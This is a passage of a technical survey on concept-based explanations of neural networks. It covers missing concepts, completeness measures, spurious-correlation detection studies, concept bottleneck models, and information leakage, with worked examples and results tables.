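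One way to handle rare exceptions is to give them more weight in training. Heidemann and colleagues did this for training images that contained only one of two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%, still well below the model's accuracy without any correlation. At a correlation of exactly 1, the method has no effect because there are no such images.

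Some real datasets are close to that extreme. Heidemann and colleagues also examined 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs and defined 43 concepts for them, such as colours, shapes and symbols. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs of concepts varied enough in the test images for them to measure each concept separately from the other. The octagonal shape and the word "stop" appear only on the stop sign, so photographs of these signs can't show which of the two a classifier relies on. Testing this would require an octagonal sign without the word or a round sign with it, but either would be unlike any sign in the classifier's training data.

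## What happens when the vocabulary lacks the concept the model uses?

Often the vocabulary lacks the concept the model uses. The method then has to describe the model with the words available, and it can credit any word that tends to accompany the missing concept. This problem differs from that of a traffic-sign vocabulary that lists both "octagon" and "stop", which contains the right answer even if the photographs can't show which one it is.

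### A model that uses snow, explained without the word "snow"

Suppose a model's score for some class is 2 when an image contains snow and 0 otherwise. The vocabulary contains "tree" but not "snow". Half of the probe images have trees, and snow appears in 80% of the images with trees and 20% of those without.

The average score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for images with trees and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the rest. If $t$ is 1 when there is a tree and 0 otherwise, the best linear explanation (by squared error) is

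$$\hat s = 0.4 + 1.2\,t .$$

The weight of 1.2 is the difference between the two averages. Snow appears in half of the images, so the score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The predictions are always 0.6 away from the mean, so their variance is 0.36, and the explanation accounts for 36% of the score's variance. If the model answers "yes" whenever the score is above 1, a formula that only uses trees gives the same answer for 80% of the images. Adding or removing a tree would never change the score, but a reader would probably conclude that the model relies on trees.

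The weight depends only on how often snow appears with and without trees:

| Snow in images with trees | Snow in images without trees | Weight of "tree" | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.2 | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | −1.2 | 36% |

The model is the same in every row. In the middle row, trees and snow are independent, and the weight on trees falls to 0. Statisticians call the error in the other rows omitted-variable bias. Collecting more images of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias. Adding "snow" to the vocabulary removes it, and the fit then gives snow a weight of 2 and trees a weight of 0. The fit can separate them because 10% of the images have trees without snow and another 10% have snow without trees.

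Concept activation vectors have the same weakness. If the network computes a number for snow and nothing that responds to trees, the vector labelled "tree" will point towards snow. That vector classifies images as tree or non-tree correctly 80% of the time, and the TCAV score for "tree" is 1. Refitting the vector against other random images won't expose the error if trees and snow are correlated in those images too.

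The unexplained 64% of the variance contains a clue to the missing concept. The formula's largest errors are on snowy pictures without trees, where it is 1.6 too low, and on pictures of trees without snow, where it is 1.6 too high. Somebody comparing these two groups would probably notice the snow. Identifying missing concepts is much harder when there are dozens of them, because the largest errors then have no single cause.

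### Measuring how much is missing

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for whether a set of concepts is sufficient. They first compute how close the activations for each part of an image are to each concept vector, setting values below a threshold to zero. A small network then tries to turn these concept scores back into activations, which go through the remaining layers of the original model. If $A_c$ is the best accuracy anyone can achieve this way, $A_f$ the accuracy of the original model and $A_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

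$$\eta = \frac{A_c - A_r}{A_f - A_r}.$$

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all the model's accuracy. In the snow example, suppose the model is always right and we use the human label "tree" as the concept score. Then completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and it drops to 0 on images where trees and snow are independent.

A vocabulary can include most of the concepts a model uses and still have low completeness. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that combines several independent yes/no concepts with "exclusive or", answering "yes" when an odd number of them are present. If the vocabulary lacks one of these concepts, the others predict the model's answer no better than guessing, and completeness is 0. Yeh and colleagues also point out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be far from sufficient, since TCAV tests each concept separately and only measures first-order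 effects.

A high score can be misleading because it compares overall accuracy rather than individual answers. A model and its reconstruction that are each 80% accurate get a score of 1 even if they make their mistakes on different images and disagree 40% of the time. The score also doesn't measure whether the concepts are named correctly. If the model relies only on snow, and the vector labelled "tree" actually points towards snow, a vocabulary consisting only of "tree" gets a perfect score.

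Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts with ConceptSHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. A concept's share is the average increase in completeness when it is added, over all possible orders of adding the concepts. With human labels for both trees and snow, adding trees first raises completeness from 0 to 0.6, and adding them second doesn't raise it at all, so their share is 0.3. Snow's share is 0.7. Trees therefore get almost a third of the credit even though the vocabulary is now complete and the model ignores trees.

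Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the model's outputs directly, which avoids the problem of equal accuracies. Their framework covers methods that encode activations as concepts and then decode them back into activations. They prove that

$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

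The fidelity error is the typical difference between the original output and the output the model gives for the decoded activations. The completeness error is the smallest such difference that any function of the concepts could achieve. $L$ is the largest factor by which the classification head can magnify a change in the activations. If $L$ is 2 and the root-mean-square reconstruction error is 0.1, the root-mean-square difference between the outputs is at most 0.2.

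The guarantee only works in one direction, because a large reconstruction error doesn't show that the vocabulary lacks anything important. For example, concepts that preserve only information about snow are complete for a model that uses only snow, even though they may reconstruct its activations very badly.

Another way to look for missing concepts is to erase the named ones. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from the model's activations and check whether the prediction changes. They look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. For some photographs of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction.

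However, erasing the rest of the vocabulary doesn't remove information that the vocabulary never covered, so "harbour" may be sufficient only together with something unnamed. A simple check is to erase the entire vocabulary. If the model still gives the same answers across many classes, it must be using something outside the vocabulary. A single class proves little, because the head has to output something even when it has no information. The check also relies on good concept vectors. If the "tree" vector points towards snow, erasing it will change the prediction and make trees look necessary.

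### Splitting a prediction into labelled and unlabelled parts

*ELUDE*, introduced earlier as a weighted sum of human labels, has a second stage for whatever those labels fail to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues first fit the weights $W_A$ of the labelled concepts $z(x)$. They then keep these weights fixed and add a contribution from the backbone's activations $a(x)$:

$$\hat y \approx W_A^\top z(x) + (U^\top V)^\top a(x).$$

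The order matters because fitting both parts at once would let the second copy the original classification head, making the labels unnecessary. $U$ also has only a few rows, so the unlabelled part can use only a few directions in activation space.

The test used a version of the scene classifier with 16 broad categories. A new linear head trained on the activations reproduced only 78.0% of the model's outputs on the probe images. The best formula made only of labelled concepts used 29 of them and reproduced 46.2%. Adding four unlabelled directions raised this to over 70%, and adding eight raised it to over 75%, close to the 78.0% limit.

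The share of predictions that the labelled concepts recovered varied widely between categories. It was 99.0% for "home or hotel" and 93.5% for commercial buildings and towns, but zero for seven of the 16 categories, including indoor transport and industrial construction. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the balance of the probe dataset may be partly responsible, as it has more images from categories such as "home or hotel".

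*ELUDE* then examined the images with the highest and lowest values along each unlabelled direction. With only one or two directions, the images suggested no clear concept. With four, one direction seemed to respond to castle-like buildings, and images of people eating had low values on another. A user could add such concepts to the vocabulary and run the procedure again, which makes *ELUDE* more useful than a completeness score alone.

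Because the labels are fitted first, they get credit for anything correlated with them, so the 46.2% shouldn't be read as the share of the model's reasoning that involves labelled concepts. In the snow example, the first stage would give "tree" its weight of 1.2. If the only activation available is the snow number, a second stage fitted by squared error would add a weight of 1.28 for snow. The combined formula would account for 77% of the variance and make trees look almost as important as snow.

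On the bird data, human labels for 112 attributes reproduced only 29.4% of the outputs of a jointly trained concept bottleneck model, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. Adding eight unlabelled directions raised the figure for the bottleneck model to over 80%. The model appears to depend on the exact values of its concept units, which yes/no labels discard, even though its vocabulary was supposed to be complete by construction.

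### Problems that nobody thought to look for

Missing concepts matter most when a model has learned something it shouldn't have. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal such a flaw to someone who didn't know what it was. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

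They created flawed models on purpose, so that they knew the right answer. They worked with X-rays of hands (to predict bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. In each case they added a signal to the training images of one class: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model did not assign to class $j$:

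$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ with the signal} \;\big|\; \text{model predicts another class without it}\big).$$

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanations in three situations. If the user knows the signal, the explanation of a spurious model should point to it. If the user doesn't know the signal and has only ordinary images, the explanations of spurious and normal models should differ enough to cause concern. If a normal model doesn't use the signal, its explanation shouldn't falsely indicate that it does.

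The study tested four kinds of attribution map and compared them using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. By its rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. On hand X-rays with the tag added, the spurious model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, but the normal model's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. All four methods had trouble with the blur, even when it was known.

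On hand X-rays without the tag, the two models' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth (guided backpropagation). Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal, though by their own scale the first three methods produced rather different maps for the two models. But separately trained networks can differ for many reasons, and an engineer usually has only one model, so can't make the comparison.

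TCAV did better when the suspected signal was in the vocabulary. It detected the model's reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, and didn't falsely flag normal models. When the vocabulary contained only the legitimate medical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the scores of spurious and normal models. The test may have missed a small difference, but an engineer would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

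The same paper reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned about possible spurious signals and others weren't. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
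|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, the other explanations all lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, so they had some use. But a 3 indicates doubt rather than rejection, and the people who saw influential training images gave the normal model the same rating.

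*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown spurious signals, and argues more optimistically that some types may be effective. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as detection. An explanation can contain a measurable trace of the spurious signal without giving a person any idea what is wrong, which they need to know to fix the model.

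### Does a larger vocabulary help?

If "snow" is missing, researchers can add it, along with every other word that might be relevant. Language models can now generate such lists in seconds. A longer list is more likely to include the right concept, but the concepts also have to be ones that the network could plausibly have learned.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the assumption behind many explanations that a network first learns concepts such as "bed" and then uses them to recognise bedrooms. If so, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. They ran the probe images through a fixed backbone trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier for each concept. For the classes, they used the scores of the model they were explaining.

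Ramaswamy and colleagues measured performance by average precision. To calculate it, you sort the images by the classifier's confidence and, at each image that has the concept, work out what share of the images so far have it. Average precision is the average of these shares, and it is 100% if all the images with the concept come first. Because rare concepts get lower scores than common ones, the researchers normalised the results as if each concept were as rare as a class (1 in 365 for scenes and 1 in 200 for birds).

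| Dataset | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Some concepts used in explanations were harder to learn than the scenes they explained. "Bathroom" scored 43.3% for learnability, while the five most important concepts in one explanation of it scored between 9.6% (screen door) and 39.9% (toilet). Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the scene itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a concept must be easy to learn to belong in a correct explanation, though being easy to learn isn't enough.

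A model certainly does not use every concept that is easy to learn. Trees may be very easy to learn, but the model in the snow example does not use them. It is less clear whether a concept must be easy to learn for a model to use it.

- **Weak evidence adds up.** Nine independent cues that are each right 70% of the time give the right answer about 90% of the time if one goes with the majority. A network could recognise bathrooms from unreliable signs of toilets, tiles, towels and mirrors, and end up better at recognising bathrooms than at recognising any of those things.
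- **A network can use a concept and then discard it.** Earlier layers might detect a toilet and pass on only the information that the room is probably a bathroom. A linear classifier that reads the last layer of the backbone would then find toilets hard to detect, even though they influenced the answer.
- **The comparison favours the classes.** The scene classifier learned from a very large collection of photographs that people had sorted by scene. The concepts only got a linear classifier on top of features learned for another purpose, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. Using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, which rules out one explanation for the gap but not the others.

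The percentages also look worse than they are because the concepts are rare. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If only 1 in 365 images has the concept, fewer than 5% of the flagged images will be correct. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.3%, so a median of 7.6% means that the classifiers had learned something. When Koh and colleagues trained a network directly on cleaned-up bird attributes, the average concept error was only 3.1%. Concept error and average precision aren't comparable, but the result suggests that some of these concepts are hard for a linear classifier using features taken from an existing network, but not for neural networks in general.

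So a concept being hard to learn doesn't always mean the network isn't using it. Still, if the network recognises bathrooms much more reliably than toilets, toilets can't be the whole explanation, and a large weight for "toilet" is suspect. A more direct test would be to edit the toilets out of bathroom pictures and see whether the network's answer changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating images with and without a concept to find causal relationships.

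### How many concepts people can use

A long explanation also has to be readable. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them scene photographs along with an explanation for each of four possible classes. Some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they found in the photograph, and the interface added up their weights for each class. Others saw ten example images per class instead. Everyone guessed which class the model had predicted.

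| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers chose only photographs for which the correct concepts would give the model's answer, so every wrong total came from people missing concepts or ticking ones that weren't there. The concept explanations had at most a small advantage over the example images. With 25 people in each of those two groups and large differences between individuals, a gap of about 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

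Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths, after seeing how many of the model's predictions each one reproduced. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Based on these results, Ramaswamy and colleagues propose limiting explanations to 32 concepts.

The limit of 32 concepts is rather arbitrary. Participants took much longer with 32 concepts than with 8, but their guesses were barely more or less accurate, and nobody did the guessing task with 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer explanation. Even so, the *ELUDE* formula for 16 scene categories already used 29 concepts and reproduced less than half of the outputs. Limiting the length of the explanation doesn't limit the vocabulary, since a method can search through thousands of words and show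 only the best 32. But the explanation will leave out many concepts the model uses, and may attribute their effects to the ones it shows.

### Concepts without a human word

Adding words to the vocabulary only helps if a suitable word exists. Yeh and colleagues note that a set of discovered concepts could be almost complete but make no sense to people. In that case, the model may be using concepts that are hard to explain in human terms.

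Chess is a good place to look for concepts that a model uses but people have no words for, because computers play it better than people and people have a rich vocabulary for it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without human supervision. The researchers extracted concepts from its internal activations that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. To test whether people could learn these concepts, they showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions.

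Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, describes the target of this research as knowledge that machines have and humans don't. Researchers must find a concept inside the network, verify that it influences the network's behaviour, and translate it into a form people can use. The grandmasters were given a set of examples, so they could learn something from a concept before anyone had named it.

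This is encouraging, but the study had only four players, all among the best in the world, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. Their success shows that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it provides little evidence about how many others humans can learn, or whether an ordinary player could learn them.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words. It starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and treats interpretability as a problem of communication between them. The new words would name either machine concepts that people need to learn or human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good word must be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information. In the paper's demonstration, one new word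 controls the length of a language model's answers and another makes its answers more varied.

People can adopt a new word for a concept their vocabulary lacks, as chess players did with "zugzwang", a position in which every possible move makes things worse. The word is much more convenient than the definition. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this line of research, adds that new words can be combined with existing ones, so people could use a model's language ability to explore and control its concepts.

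The experiments show that people can use a new word to control a model more precisely, which is useful. But they don't support the strongest claim, that a new word can give people access to a concept they lacked, because "length" and "variety" are ordinary concepts that already have names.

If people learn a new word's meaning from examples, they face the same problem as with probe images. A set of chess positions may have several things in common, and the player may focus on a different one from the one the network uses. Testing the player on new positions would reveal some of these misunderstandings, but not those where both interpretations lead to the same move.

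Finally, people have to learn the new words. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants who had to check for 32 concepts missed more than 40% of those present, even though the concepts were familiar things such as beds and sinks. A network may have thousands of unnamed concepts, and its successor may have different ones. New words are therefore most promising where a few would be valuable enough to justify the effort of learning them, as they might be for a professional chess player.

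## Does building concepts into the model make its explanations true?

In a concept bottleneck model, the classification head receives only the predicted concepts, so we don't have to guess what the head used. But the explanation is true only if the predictions contain what their names suggest.

### The case for interpretability by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that trying to explain black boxes perpetuates bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. She proposed using models that are interpretable in the first place.

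The reasoning is strong. An explanation added after a model is built is a second model that approximates the first. If it always matched the original, people could use it instead, and wherever it differs, it describes the original incorrectly.

The explanation of a bottleneck with a linear head comes from the head's own weights, not from a second model. Suppose the head adds 1.5 to the score for severe arthritis when an X-ray shows a bone spur. The explanation lists that same 1.5. A radiologist who thinks the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image can correct the model's bone spur prediction.

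Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on the knee X-rays by replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded. The typical error in the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network's activations recovered the bird concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models, which had those concepts built in. The classifiers' average concept error was 9.3%, compared with 3.1–3.4% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate classifier of this kind wouldn't show how to change one concept in the network while leaving the others alone.

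Concept bottlenecks may also make a model more robust. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, and the jointly trained bottleneck's was 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them. They caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

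### How a concept unit can carry more than its concept

Suppose a unit labelled "conical beak" outputs 0.9 for sparrows and 0.7 for finches. Both birds have conical beaks, and a reader would take both numbers to mean "present". But a head that computes $10c - 8$ from the output $c$ gets +1 for the sparrow and −1 for the finch, and the explanation will attribute this difference to the beak. This problem is called leakage, and it occurs when a unit carries information beyond the concept in its name.

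Whether a model learns to exploit such differences depends on how its two parts are trained.

- In independent training, the head learns from the true labels. These are 1 for both birds, so the head has no opportunity to learn the trick. It may still receive 0.9 and 0.7 when the model is in use, and these are unlike the values it learned from.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns from the concept labels alone, and the head then learns from its outputs. If the predictor happens to be less confident about finches, the head can use that.
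- In joint training, the error on the species also changes the concept predictor. If a gap between 0.9 and 0.7 helps to separate the species, training will tend to create one.

Koh and colleagues compared all three:

| Training | Species error (birds) | Concept error (birds) | Error in severity grade (knees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
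| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

Joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two methods lost on the birds. It made little difference for the knees, perhaps because radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade, so the units didn't need to encode much else.

The jointly trained bird model also had the lowest concept error, so the error rate does not reveal leakage. If a prediction above 0.5 counts as "present", the conical beak unit makes no mistakes on sparrows and finches, yet the head can distinguish the two perfectly from the unit's output.

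### Measuring the extra information

Researchers noticed the problem soon after bottleneck models came back into use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts the early evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used attribution maps to show that accurate concept predictors may rely on features other than those of their concept. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that continuous outputs, such as probabilities, let the head use information about other concepts or the class.

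Havasi and colleagues (2022) proposed a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. The sparrow and the finch then both get a 1, and the head can't separate them by their beaks. Rounding also makes concept accuracy a much better check for additional information, because a hard unit can only carry it by being wrong for some images, which lowers concept accuracy.

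To measure leakage one needs a way to count information. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class $Y$, measured in bits, and the mutual information $I(A;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know $A$. For the output $\hat c_i$ of a concept unit and the true label $c_i$, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* defines task leakage as

$$\frac{I(\hat c_i; Y)}{H(Y)} - \frac{I(c_i; Y)}{H(Y)},$$

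with any negative result counted as zero. The first term is the share of the uncertainty about the class that the unit's output removes, and the second is the share that the label removes.

If sparrows and finches are equally common, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The label "conical beak" gives no information about which of the two birds is in the picture, while the unit's output identifies the bird with certainty. The task leakage is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. A second measure, inter-concept leakage, is how much more the outputs for two concepts reveal about each other than the two labels do.

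These measures compare the amount of information, not what it is about, so a unit that lost half a bit of information about beaks and gained half a bit about plumage could score zero.

### Training against leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate the cause in the training objective. It rewards a unit for containing the concept but doesn't reward it for leaving out anything else. The result is what information theory calls a sufficient representation, meaning that one can recover the concept from the unit's output. A minimal representation would contain nothing else about the image. If $Z_j$ is the output of unit $j$, $C_j$ its concept label and $X$ the image, minimality requires

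$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0 .$$

This means that once we know the label, the image gives no further information about the output. The conical beak unit doesn't meet this condition, because among birds with conical beaks, its output still depends on the species.

Their remedy gives each unit a fixed target. For a yes/no concept, the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the model minimises

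$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C,j} + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2 ,$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's output, $L_Y$ the error on the class and $L_{C,j}$ the error on concept $j$. The last term is new. It pulls sparrows and finches towards the same value, and random noise added to the outputs helps to drown out any small difference that remains.

No real concept predictor can be exactly minimal. A blurred photograph should make the model less confident that a bird's beak is conical, but then the output depends on the blur as well as the label. A strong penalty discourages this uncertainty along with leakage.

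Almudévar and colleagues ran one test on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a coloured room. The class was the object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size. They measured how much the units revealed about the colours of the floor and walls, as a share of the uncertainty about those colours. For the birds, they left out about half of the attribute groups and measured how much the units revealed about the missing ones.

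| Model | Shapes3D: missing factors revealed | Shapes3D: class accuracy | Birds: missing factors revealed | Birds: class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The ordinary bottleneck clearly leaked information about shape, since it identified the shape every time from units that were supposed to contain only colour and size. A strong penalty worked as a remedy, reducing accuracy to 30.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four shapes.

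The weak penalty removed nearly all information about the floor and the walls, but accuracy stayed at 100%, so the units must still have carried information about the shape. The leakage measure did not detect this because it covers only the factors the researchers chose to check.

The ordinary bottleneck's units also leaked information that was irrelevant to the task. They removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the picture's orientation, while the minimal versions removed none.

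The remedy did much less on real photographs. The reduction for the birds, from 3.8% to 2.4%, is small given the reported uncertainty of about one percentage point on each figure, and class accuracy fell by four points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing everything remains difficult when images vary a lot.

Concept embedding models instead represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves more room for other information. In images of objects on a robot arm, these embeddings removed 43.2% of the uncertainty about a missing factor, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network and 28.1% for an ordinary bottleneck.

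The f-CBM model in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* takes both a picture and a text, and its training objective penalises an estimate of the task leakage defined above. The model also replaces the linear head, which multiplies each concept by a weight and so can't express, for example, that a concept stops mattering above a certain level. Joint training may compensate for this limitation by encoding extra information in the concept units. The new head, which a person can still inspect, has a separate curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the results.

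On news articles from four categories (sports, music, food and technology), the leakage penalty lowered average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The new head lowered leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. These figures appear to be averages over models with and without the other component. Together with the complete model's leakage of 0.005, they suggest that the new head reduced leakage only when combined with the penalty.

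The complete model was 97.7% accurate on the news, against 98.5% for the same backbone without a bottleneck. Two other jointly trained bottlenecks had similar accuracy but leakage scores of 0.377 and 0.388. On 15 bird species, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy, better than the other bottlenecks but well below the 91.3% of the network without one. With a larger backbone, f-CBM leaked more on the birds (0.045) than an independently trained model (0.025).

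This is good progress, but the test is more lenient than the numbers suggest:

- Nobody labelled the news articles by hand. A language model proposed 195 concepts, and other networks scored how well each one fitted the text and the picture. If the score for "athletic performance" is itself higher for food articles than for technology articles, the leakage measure treats that difference as legitimate.
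- The measure examines one concept at a time. If 195 units each leaked 0.005 of the information about the category, and each leaked a different part, the total would be 0.98, or nearly all of it.
- The bird photographs had no captions, so the researchers generated them from each bird's attribute labels. The model therefore received a description of the concepts it was supposed to detect.

### When a clean bottleneck costs accuracy

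In the earlier snow example, 10% of the pictures have trees without snow and another 10% have snow without trees. If the task is to detect snow and the only concept in the vocabulary is "tree", a bottleneck that passes on just whether a picture has trees can't be right more than 80% of the time.

Now suppose the "tree" unit outputs 0.9 for trees with snow, 0.7 for trees without snow, 0.3 for snow without trees and 0.1 for neither. If anything above 0.5 again counts as "present", the unit is always right about trees. A head that predicts "snow" when the output is above 0.8 is right 90% of the time, and a nonlinear head can be right every time. All accuracy above 80% comes from leakage. When the vocabulary is incomplete, one has to either give up that accuracy or accept a bottleneck that leaks.

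Espinosa Zarlenga would give up the clean bottleneck. Real concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete because it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. People also won't make much use of a model that is much less accurate than an ordinary network, however clean its concepts are.

The proposal is to control leakage rather than eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the concept representation has a part that a correction overwrites and a remainder $R$ that it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold. The first, sufficiency, says that the remainder contains everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts:

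$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept sits in the part that a correction overwrites. To encourage both, training includes an additional term, the error in predicting the class after someone sets every concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves, under some assumptions, that minimising this term achieves sufficiency. The argument for localisation is more tentative. If a concept's correct value is always available in the same place, learning to use it there should be easier than learning to store it again elsewhere.

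The main experiment compared two bird classifiers that had only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One was an independently trained bottleneck with very little leakage. The other was a hybrid model with 500 extra units that can encode any information, and it was trained with the additional term. The hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the bottleneck. Its concept predictions were about as good, and it responded better to corrections.

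Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two heads. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two cleaner models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the additional term, the average overlap was 2.01. By the usual measures, the hybrid is no less interpretable, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that claims to the contrary can't be tested until someone defines "interpretable".

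An explanation can be called true if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determines the model's answer. The hybrid is 26 percentage points more accurate than the cleaner model, and nearly all of that gain must come from information that its 22 concepts don't cover. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much the 500 free units contribute together, since many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. An explanation that lists only the concepts would leave out much of what determines the answer.

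Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete vocabulary, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the model's predictions with having enough information to solve the task. If a bottleneck has no leakage, its concepts fully determine the head's prediction, including any mistake, even when they aren't enough to identify the bird in the picture.

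The better argument is that a partial explanation of an accurate model can be more useful than a complete explanation of a bad one. This is often true, as long as people know the explanation is partial. Free units make this easier to disclose, because with a linear head one can add up their contributions and report the total next to the concepts. That isn't possible when the extra information leaks into a unit labelled "conical beak".

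Koh and colleagues had already considered adding a route that bypasses the concepts when the vocabulary is incomplete. They warned that this makes corrections less reliable, because the extra route may also carry information about the concept a person is trying to correct.

### What a correction proves

Correcting a leaky model's concepts can make its predictions worse. In the beak example, a birdwatcher confirms that the finch has a conical beak and raises the unit from 0.7 to 1. The head now computes 10 × 1 − 8 = +2, so the model misclassifies the finch as a sparrow.

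Koh and colleagues found this effect in a jointly trained knee model that gave very little weight to the concepts. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts could make ordinary bottlenecks worse. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only one of four models that consistently improved with more corrections.

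If correct information makes the predictions worse, either the head uses the units for something other than their named concepts, or it can't handle values unlike those it was trained on. The second problem can easily arise in the jointly trained bird models because their heads take logits rather than probabilities, and no finite logit means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's training values instead. A version whose head took probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version.

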